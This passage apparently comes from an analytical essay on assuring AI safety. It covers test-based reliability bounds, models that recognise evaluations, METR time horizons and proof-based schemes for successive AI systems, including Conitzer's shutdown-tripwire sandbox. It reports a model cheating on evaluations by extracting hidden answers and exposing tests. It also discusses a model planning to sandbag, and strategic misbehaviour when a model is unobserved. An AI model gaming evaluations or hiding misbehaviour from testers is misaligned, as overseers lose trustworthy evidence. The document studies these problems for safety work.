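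An agent behind the spending gate may still pay the wrong supplier. Suppose the owner gives it *n* test orders and it makes no mistakes. If it makes a mistake on each order with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

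When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean tests give a bound of 3%, and a bound of 10⁻⁴ requires 30,000 clean tests. If the agent makes one mistake in those 30,000, the bound rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

As with the dam wall, the probability that this particular agent is below the bound also depends on what the owner had reason to believe before the tests, so the 95% is not that probability.

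A bound of 10⁻⁴ is too weak for the most dangerous machines. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They don't consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support a claim that a system meets this requirement, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

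In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion. An observer may have good reasons to start with more confidence, but they show that anyone who concludes after 1,000 hours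 of testing that the system will probably run for a million must have more or less believed this before testing.

Testing is more practical for systems that receive few inputs and can process each one quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, the test time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months if the system receives one input a day instead of ten a second and each test takes a tenth of a second. This is encouraging for AI systems that answer occasional questions, especially as developers can run many copies at once. But someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing it. For an AI that writes long programs or designs experiments, checking the results could be most of the work.

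### Repairs and extrapolation

Testers normally repair a system when it fails, so its failure rate should fall over time. Engineers fit curves called reliability growth models to this improvement and use them to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. In the fitted trend, the rate fell by a factor of about four with each bug removed.

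At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement allows a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Nobody could therefore complete the repairs or check that the trend still held.

Testing tends to reveal the most common faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and they see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the program for a long time again. The same problem arises when developers retrain a model to correct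 one kind of answer, because the training may change its other answers.

### A bound for systems that sometimes fail

Most AI systems fail some of their tests. Hoeffding's inequality, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, covers this case. If a system fails a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent tests and its true failure rate is *p*, then for any margin ε above zero

P(*p* ≥ *p̂* + ε) ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²).

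For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, which gives ε = √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 test orders, ε is about √(3/20,000), or 0.012. If the agent pays the wrong supplier in 50 of them, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most about 1.7%.

If an agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its failure rate, while the rule of three gives 0.03%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it uses the same margin for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most by chance. Reducing that margin to 10⁻⁴ would take about 150 million tests.

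Both bounds are theorems, but they apply to the agent's real work only if the tests are independent samples of the orders it will receive in use, which is an empirical assumption. Kang and Kim don't accept an argument as assurance if it treats such an assumption about data as an axiom. They call this kind of argument "mere derivation".

Test questions can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a developer produces 10,000 questions by rewording 20 originals, and the system always treats the versions of a question alike. The developer has then effectively run 20 tests, so the margin is about 0.27 instead of 0.012.

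### When use differs from the tests

Even independent tests may not represent the conditions in which a system is used. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Even a small difference between the tests and real use can matter a great deal. Suppose the agent passes 30,000 tests, but 1% of real orders are of a kind the tests omitted, perhaps because the invoice is in another language. If the agent gets all of these wrong, its error rate is at least 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% bound. An ordinary program would probably get some of them right, and a careful tester might notice the gap and add such invoices. Tests are harder to keep up to date for a more capable system, because its owner will give it new tools and new kinds of work,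 and other people may adapt to it, like the drivers around self-driving cars.

### When the system recognises the test

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experiment in which researchers wanted digital organisms to copy themselves slowly, and checked their speed during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly at all other times, without being programmed to do so and without any awareness of the experiment.

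Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times. If the company never catches the assistant writing insecure code, the company releases it for 10,000 uses. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code once it is in use.

Suppose a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, both in tests and in use. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the assistant passed every test, the odds that it is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

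Now suppose the assistant can recognise every test. A misaligned assistant then writes secure code during the tests and passes as reliably as an aligned one. The probability of misalignment therefore stays at 50%, however many tests the company runs.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real use at all, it has to choose one rate *p* of insecure code for both. Suppose it gains only from insecure code in real use. Its best choice maximises (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p*, the chance of passing multiplied by the rate afterwards, which gives *p* = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code in the 10,000 uses. A clean run lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. But the rule of three still gives a valid bound of 3 in 1,000, since the assistant's rate is about 1 in 1,000. The tests therefore limit the damage, even though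 they provide little evidence about what the assistant prefers.

Real tests fall between these cases, because an AI will sometimes find a clue. Suppose one real use in a hundred contains something that no test contains, such as a password that opens a genuine bank account. If the assistant writes insecure code only on those occasions, it will pass any number of tests and still produce about 100 pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses. Kovařík and colleagues find that clues that reveal a test can do less harm to the evaluation. If many tests are obviously tests but nothing marks real uses as real, a misaligned assistant may do best to misbehave whenever it sees no clue, and more tests can then help to catch it. A developer therefore has to make each test realistic and also ensure that every situation in real use could have appeared in a test.

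*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a finite set of tests can't distinguish between two policies that behave identically in every situation the tests cover but differently elsewhere. The test results have the same probabilities under both policies, so no analysis of them can show which one the system has. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. It doesn't establish that ordinary training produces such policies, and Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. To show that such a model is possible, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. This behavior was less reliable when the prompt conveyed the same purpose indirectly.

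One illustration is a robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half the layouts in use do. One robot depends on the guardrails to find its way, while another treats them as a sign of a test and takes a dangerous shortcut when they are missing. Both robots pass every test, so the tests can't distinguish the fragile robot from the strategic one, although a developer would want to repair the two in different ways.

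Santos-Grueiro also proves a more useful result, that a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use only as far as its observations let it tell them apart. Suppose an AI sees an equal mix of test cases and real cases, one at a time, and the best possible guesser with the same observations could classify 55% of them correctly. The AI's rate of bad behaviour in use can then exceed its rate in tests by at most 10 percentage points. For this bound to guarantee a difference below 0.01 percentage points, the guesser would have to be right no more than 50.005% of the time. This is very hard to achieve, particularly for long tasks, which give an AI more chances to notice something odd.

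Some evidence suggests that language models recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a test where a high score in biology would supposedly prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that developers need evidence from inside the system as well as from its behaviour. In response to similar suggestions, Kovařík and colleagues argue that an advanced AI might know about such inspections and try to defeat them too, though this may be harder. The proof about the spending gate doesn't have this weakness, because it assumes nothing about the agent.

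### METR's time horizon

Developers can also test what a system can do, and argue from a low score that it could not cause a disaster even if it tried. One widely used measure of ability is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

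METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to the relation between human time and the AI's success rate. One way to write the curve is

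P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how steeply success declines. Take an invented model with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1. It completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon is only 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

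For dangerous abilities, the low-success end of the curve matters more. Someone who can try a cyberattack a hundred times may need only a 1% chance of success each time. The same curve gives a 1% success rate for tasks that take a person 198 hours, far longer than the tasks for which METR's estimates are reliable.

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To make an estimate, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and that METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Running the same tasks again would help only a little, because attempts at one task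 tend to have the same result. On tasks of about two hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third. METR needs more long tasks, which are expensive to write and to time.

With data this thin, the result also depends more on how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

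### One model, three horizons

Cheating caused a much larger discrepancy in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

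| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same attempts can give such different horizons. Suppose a model attempts a set of 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 40% of its attempts, cheating in 40% and failing in 20%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With *k* = 1, the corresponding horizons are about 11, 32 and 64 hours. METR's figures are even further apart. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

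The right way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so more data would not settle it. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone who wants to know whether the model could break out of a sandbox should care about its ability to find and exploit flaws in a test environment.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may have been a sensible judgement, but METR was relying on the trend in place of a measurement that could have shown whether the trend still held.

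METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. But METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This model had already reasoned about the evaluation it was in. According to METR, tests before release can't show whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour better.

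### Where the trend leads

METR has found that AI time horizons grow roughly exponentially. Extrapolating this trend assumes that a doubling represents the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a more flexible model of how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

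The tasks also differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring and the absence of other people or AI agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on such tasks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter than forecast, and that the gap is growing. Overestimating dangerous abilities is safer than underestimating them, but developers can't count on the tests always overestimating.

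In November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

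A related forecast has already proved too low, which is the dangerous direction. It concerned the tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters because developers read that reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026 and predicted that the 50% horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly reached the top of that set of tests as well.

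## Proving that safety carries over to the next system

Tests and trends describe systems that people have already built, and forecasts about the next one can be badly wrong. A proof can cover cases nobody has seen. For example, the spending gate's invariant holds after every request the agent will ever make. Some researchers have hoped to prove something similar about a series of AI systems, treating each new system as one more step.

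### The scaffolding strategy

In slides from 2011, Omohundro wrote that making advanced AI safe raises so many subtle questions that people will need AI systems to help answer them, but that those systems have to be safe too. He proposed working in stages, with developers limiting each system enough to make it safe and each system designing the next.

The first system, S₁, should provably have five properties:

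- It runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It reliably shuts down in specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in specified ways.
- It starts no computation that violates these properties.

For example, S₁ might run on one computer without a network connection, use at most 64 gigabytes of memory and stop after eight hours. Engineers can state these limits without deciding what people value, as long as they have a formal model of the computer, its software and its surroundings. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on Omohundro's website, recommends severely restricting the system's surroundings at first and leaves proofs about systems that operate freely in the world for the longer term.

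People would use S₁ to design S₂, which would have fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees. They would also use S₁ to design better hardware for S₂. Omohundro warns in his slides that "Proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model", and that today's hardware is not designed to be modelled accurately. S₂ would then improve on these designs and help create S₃, and so on.

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared the plan to building a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so ancient builders supported it with a wooden form until it could stand on its own. The limited AI systems would serve as the form. They would model human values and ways of governing, and construct safety proofs for their less limited successors. He thought people could build powerful technology this way "without significant risk along the development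 path".

In the abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) promises "high confidence of safety at each stage of development". At the first stage, that confidence comes from a proof about a confined program on a modelled computer. That proof does not support the ones needed at later stages, which are about systems that act in the world and serve human values. The later proofs would depend on a good world model and a good specification of values. The earlier systems are supposed to help produce both, and people would have to be able to tell whether the results were good.

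The five properties also limit what S₁ does without requiring its designs to be good. Suppose S₁ stays on its computer, stops on time and gives its owners a chip design with a subtle fault. S₁ has satisfied all five properties, but if people build the chip, the proof about S₂ will rest on a false model of S₂'s hardware.

The later version of the plan relies more on machines to enforce the rules. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet their specifications. AI systems would discover algorithms, write the programs and search for the proofs. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and no AI would write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would extract what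 a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The compact proofs described earlier were about networks that pick the largest of a few numbers, so researchers are a long way from doing this for a language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is probably the only way to control superintelligent AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof in that theory. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. This is correct for a finite machine that engineers have described completely. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one does not show that an attack exists.

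### The claim as an induction

The scaffolding strategy has the form of a proof by induction:

1. S₁ is safe.
2. If S*ₙ* is safe, then S*ₙ*₊₁ is safe.

If both statements are true, every system in the series is safe, however long the series runs. As with the spending gate, the difficulty is finding a condition that each step preserves. The condition has to be something like "does no harm, and produces only successors that also meet this condition", because a harmless system can design a harmful successor. As the faulty chip shows, the condition must cover designs that a system hands to people as well as programs it starts itself.

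A system's performance can be a poor guide to how its descendants will perform. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that improve themselves by editing their own code. Other researchers had favoured the versions that scored best on programming tests, assuming that these would lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. They measured ability, but developers have no obvious reason to expect harmlessness to carry over more reliably.

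Nobody will be certain of step 2 for real systems. If it holds for each new system with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it holds for twenty in a row with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and for a hundred with probability of about 0.37. To be 99% sure of all twenty, developers would need a probability of about 0.9995 for each. If the series never ends, any fixed chance of failure makes the probability that step 2 always holds approach zero, so the chance of failure has to shrink with later systems. If it is 1% for the first, 0.5% for the second, 0.25% for the third and so on, the total risk stays below 2%. The argument therefore requires Omohundro's plan to give each system stronger guarantees than the last.

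Independence is a poor assumption because the same verifier may check every proof against the same specification, using the same model of the hardware. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all twenty hold can be anywhere from 80%, if no two steps can fail together, to 99%, if the only possible flaw is a shared one that breaks all of them at once. A shared flaw can therefore make the 82% calculated by assuming independence too low.

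The 1% will not stay the same. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the verifier has a bug that only a very capable system could find and exploit. The first ten systems are too weak to find it, so their steps hold whether or not the bug exists, but the eleventh can find it. The chance that the eleventh step fails is still 5%, because the ten successes are no evidence about the bug. Someone who treated the steps as independent trials with the same failure rate would become more confident after each success.

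### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

In Omohundro's plan, the earlier system helps establish step 2 of the induction. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that relies on proof runs into a logical difficulty when it tries to approve a successor like itself.

Suppose S₁ acts only when it has found a proof, in some theory *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build S₂, which follows the same rule in the same theory but thinks faster and finds proofs that S₁ would miss. S₁ can't list S₂'s future actions and check each one, because if it could, it would hardly need S₂. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, a report from 2015, describe the general problem as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent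 than it is. S₁ has to argue in general terms:

1. S₂ will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So every action that S₂ takes will be safe.

S₁ can establish the first line by reading S₂'s code. But it also needs to prove the second line in *T*, the only theory it uses, and Löb's theorem prevents this. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if *T* is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove.

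Suppose *T* can prove that wiring 500 to a stranger is unsafe. If *T* could also prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that it never proves that the transfer is safe. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that the transfer is safe, so *T* would have proved its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if *T* is consistent.

Löb's theorem extends this to statements that *T* can't refute. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" but doesn't prove φ. Adding "φ is false" to *T* as an axiom gives a consistent theory, because *T* doesn't prove φ. This enlarged theory proves that φ is false, and therefore that *T* doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent. A consistent theory has again proved its own consistency, which is impossible, so *T* must prove φ.

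S₁ therefore can't use this argument to approve S₂, even if *T* is sound and S₂ would never do any harm. It can't approve an exact copy of itself this way either. People who already believe that *T* is sound can accept the argument, but a system can't use it to certify its successor from within the theory they share.

Kang and Kim showed that if a theory is consistent, any safety property it proves is true of the model. It would therefore be enough for S₁ to prove that *T* is consistent. But *T* can't prove its own consistency, so this weaker requirement fails for the same reason.

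### Weaker and weaker theories

S₁ can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Adding to an ordinary theory *T*₀ the principle that whatever *T*₀ proves is true gives a stronger theory, *T*₁. Adding the same principle about *T*₁ gives *T*₂, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₂₀ can prove that the theorems of *T*₁₉ are true, so it can approve a successor that uses *T*₁₉. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₁₈.

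After twenty successors, the agent uses *T*₀ and can't approve a successor that also uses *T*₀. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand successors, but the series still ends. An agent could start with a theory that combines all the numbered ones and lets it trust each of them. But it would still have to choose a particular number for its successor, and the number would drop with each successor after that.

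Logicians have proved that no computer program can list an endless series of consistent theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. The theories also get weaker along the series, so each new system is unable to prove some statements that its predecessor could, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

A developer who expects to build ten more systems could start with *T*₁₀ and build them all without running out of levels. The limit is more serious for an agent that changes itself constantly, because every revision, however small, uses up a level.

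### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. One method, called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action will cause no harm for the next κ steps. The theory also has a limited principle of self-trust: if it proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

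S₁ can now approve S₂. Because S₂ will act only on a proof that there will be no harm for κ steps, S₁ can conclude that there will be no harm for κ − 1 steps after S₂ takes over. S₁ takes one step to build S₂, and it can check that step itself. Together, these make up the κ steps that S₁ had to prove safe. S₂ can approve S₃ by the same argument in the same theory, and each later system can approve its successor in the same way.

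The principle doesn't lead to a contradiction, because it applies only when κ is above zero, which the theory can't prove. If the theory's other axioms are true, one can show by induction that its theorems are true for every whole number κ. People looking at the system from outside can therefore conclude that no harm occurs within any finite number of steps, and so that none ever occurs. This works well for safety properties, since a violation always happens at some definite step. It doesn't work for a goal with no deadline, such as curing a disease eventually, because each agent can leave the work to its successor.

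Other methods replace proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and three colleagues showed that a system of beliefs can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though describing them exactly would lead to paradox. They proved that such beliefs exist but gave no way to compute them. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later probabilities. Developers can't use it to approve their next system, because it is far too slow to run on real problems and its guarantee applies in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

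Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that compares the expected value of keeping its present design with the expected value of changing it. The usual argument assumes that the agent knows its future self will make the best choice. If the agent's knowledge of that choice is slightly wrong, the error carries over to the final guarantee without growing. An error of 0.01 in value, for example, would mean that no change looks better than the present design by more than 0.01. This is encouraging, but the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every change the agent might make, including those it has never tried. Otherwise, a large enough error about one unusual change could lead the agent to make it.

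These methods show how an agent could trust its successor's reasoning. They assume that both have the right specification and a model that fits the world, so they don't help with the rest of step 2.

### A verifier that stays outside

A fixed external verifier avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem if it checks the right thing. Suppose a verifier *V* stands between every system in the series and the outside world, and no system can act or start a successor until *V* has accepted a proof in *T* that the step is safe. The condition that carries over from each system to the next is that everything the system does has passed through *V*. Each system meets this condition because of where *V* is placed, regardless of which theory the system reasons in.

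To conclude that a system is safe because *V* accepted it, someone still has to assume that what *T* proves is true. With a fixed verifier, people make this assumption once, from outside, instead of asking S₁ to prove it about S₂. They need no new assumption about logic for S₃ or S₃₀. Tegmark and Omohundro have this arrangement in mind when they forbid AI to write the proof checker. They point out that such a checker can be small, citing one for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python.

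The obstacle can return if *V* approves only whole programs. Suppose S₂'s rule is to take any action that it can prove safe in *T*. Proving in *T* that this program never does harm would usually require proving that whatever *T* proves is true, which *T* cannot do, so *V* would reject S₂ even if it were safe. The solution is for *V* to check S₂'s actions as they arise, as well as its code at the start. *V* then has to keep up with everything S₂ does and judge its effects on the world, with the difficulties described earlier for gatekeepers.

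The guarantee from a fixed verifier also depends on the verifier not changing. If engineers want to replace *T* with a stronger theory that can prove *T* consistent, no proof in *T* can show that the new theory is consistent, so people have to decide whether to trust it. This may seldom be necessary, since the theories in current proof checkers are already strong enough for almost all of mathematics. Repairs are more common, as the bugs in Lean's kernel showed. If Lean's developers had used the faulty kernel to check a proof that its replacement was sound, a passing result would have been very weak evidence.

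Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which govern how other contracts can be changed. A meta-contract might specify a voting procedure for updating another contract. This could guarantee that nobody changes the verifier without a vote, but not that the voters choose a sound replacement, especially if an AI has advised them how to vote.

The model of the world must also stay accurate for every system in the series. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and argues that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Revisions of basic physics are rare, but more ordinary surprises would have the same effect. For example, S₁₀ may be able to send a signal by varying how much power its computer uses, even if S₁ could not. If the model leaves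 out power use, *V* will keep accepting valid proofs that no longer apply to the real machine.

### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer tries to prove that people building a series of systems will stop before they build a dangerous one, not that each successor is safe.

His design puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes. Developers make the outer one as strong as they can, and the inner one weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities can get out of it. A button between the two shuts the AI down. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down by pressing this button, and if it can't, its second goal is to be helpful. The AI therefore does useful work if it is too weak to reach the button, and shuts itself down if it is strong enough to get out of the inner sandbox.

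Developers need to give the AI a separate way out of the inner sandbox for each ability that worries them. If they fear that it could gain free access to the internet, they can set up a web page that opens the sandbox as soon as anyone visits, and tell the AI about the page. If they fear manipulation, they can provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, which have to be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to so that it solves them first. The AI has a reason to set off these tripwires, whereas tripwires usually have to catch a system that may want to avoid them, since many goals give an agent a reason to stay on.

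Conitzer describes each AI by a capabilities vector, a list of scores for different abilities. One vector is lower than another if every score in it is lower. His theorem assumes that for every dangerous vector *c* there is a lower vector *a* such that:

- (a) An AI with the abilities in *a*, or any greater ones, can get out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) People will at some point try an AI with abilities *b* between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
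- (c) That AI will immediately get out and press the button.
- (d) People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The conclusion is that people never create an AI with dangerous abilities. If they did, then by (b) they would first have tried a weaker AI that could get out of the inner sandbox. That AI would have pressed the button, and they would have stopped before creating the dangerous one.

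The proof is short because its assumptions contain nearly everything it needs to establish. It shows that a warning works if it always comes in time and everyone heeds it, and it uses no facts about sandboxes, buttons or shutdown. If we replaced the button with a bell, and assumed that an AI of intermediate ability always rings it and that people always stop when they hear it, the same proof would show that people never build a dangerous AI.

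If only one ability matters, the assumptions can be stated as a few numbers. Suppose an AI can escape the inner sandbox at a score of 50 and becomes dangerous at 80. If developers build systems that score 40 and then 60, the second presses the button and they stop. If they go straight from 40 to 90, they have built a dangerous system without warning. To rule this out, they need each increase to be less than 30, and they need to know all these numbers before they train the next system.

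Developers could widen the gap by making the inner sandbox easier to leave, for example by requiring a score of only 20. But then any AI that scores above 20 switches itself off instead of working. The scheme therefore limits how capable a useful AI can be, which gives developers a reason to set the required score close to the dangerous level.

The assumptions also imply that the AI in (b) is not dangerous. If it were, the assumptions would apply to it too, and people would have stopped at a weaker system and never built it. So there must be a range of abilities in which an AI can get out but can't yet do serious harm, and developers must build a system in that range.

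When AIs have several abilities, the exits have to catch every dangerous combination of them. Suppose one AI would be dangerous with a score of 90 at hacking and 20 at persuasion, and another with the reverse. A web page that only a good hacker can reach will catch AIs like the first, but the second may never reach it. The developers then need a second exit for persuasive AIs, and another for each further danger they can think of, so they face the familiar problem of writing a complete specification. Conitzer says that assumption (a) requires them to anticipate all dangerous capabilities.

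Assumption (c) concerns the AI's goal, and Conitzer gives several examples of how a goal of shutting down can go wrong. If the goal is only to press the button, the AI might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to keep pressing it. If the goal is only to be off, it might choose a destructive way to achieve that, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. He suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, but an AI with this goal could still delay. For example, it might reason that other AI systems are in the same position and think the same way, so if it helps them shut down before it presses the button, they will probably do the same for it. Conitzer concedes that this may seem fanciful for today's systems, but the assumption has to hold for systems that reason at a human level or beyond.

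Assumption (d) is about how developers behave. After a system switches itself off, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and turn it back on to get their work done. Conitzer thinks this could make sense if they first studied what happened and learned something that made them comfortable continuing. If they only make the exit harder each time, the failsafe becomes pointless. A verifier can check that the theorem follows from (d), but developers can still violate (d).

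Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says he states them to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof, not to persuade anyone that all will be well. He then asks whether one could prove the more modest claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Such a proof would not require developers to anticipate every danger. Even an incomplete set of exits might help, because an AI may develop an ability that opens one of them before it develops the ability that nobody foresaw.

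The modest claim isn't true in general either. An AI that was more powerful than its developers intended might turn out to be good for everyone, and switching it off would be a loss. Conitzer therefore has to assume that people want any AI with uncomfortable abilities shut down, whatever good it might have done. He also describes how the shutdown itself could do damage, if an AI works well for years and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finds the exit and shuts down. To make this less likely, he suggests exits that an AI either finds at once or never finds. But if the AI found the exit because of a widely publicised discovery, the older systems that people fall back on might use the same discovery to switch themselves off too.

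## Judging staged development by proof and by evidence

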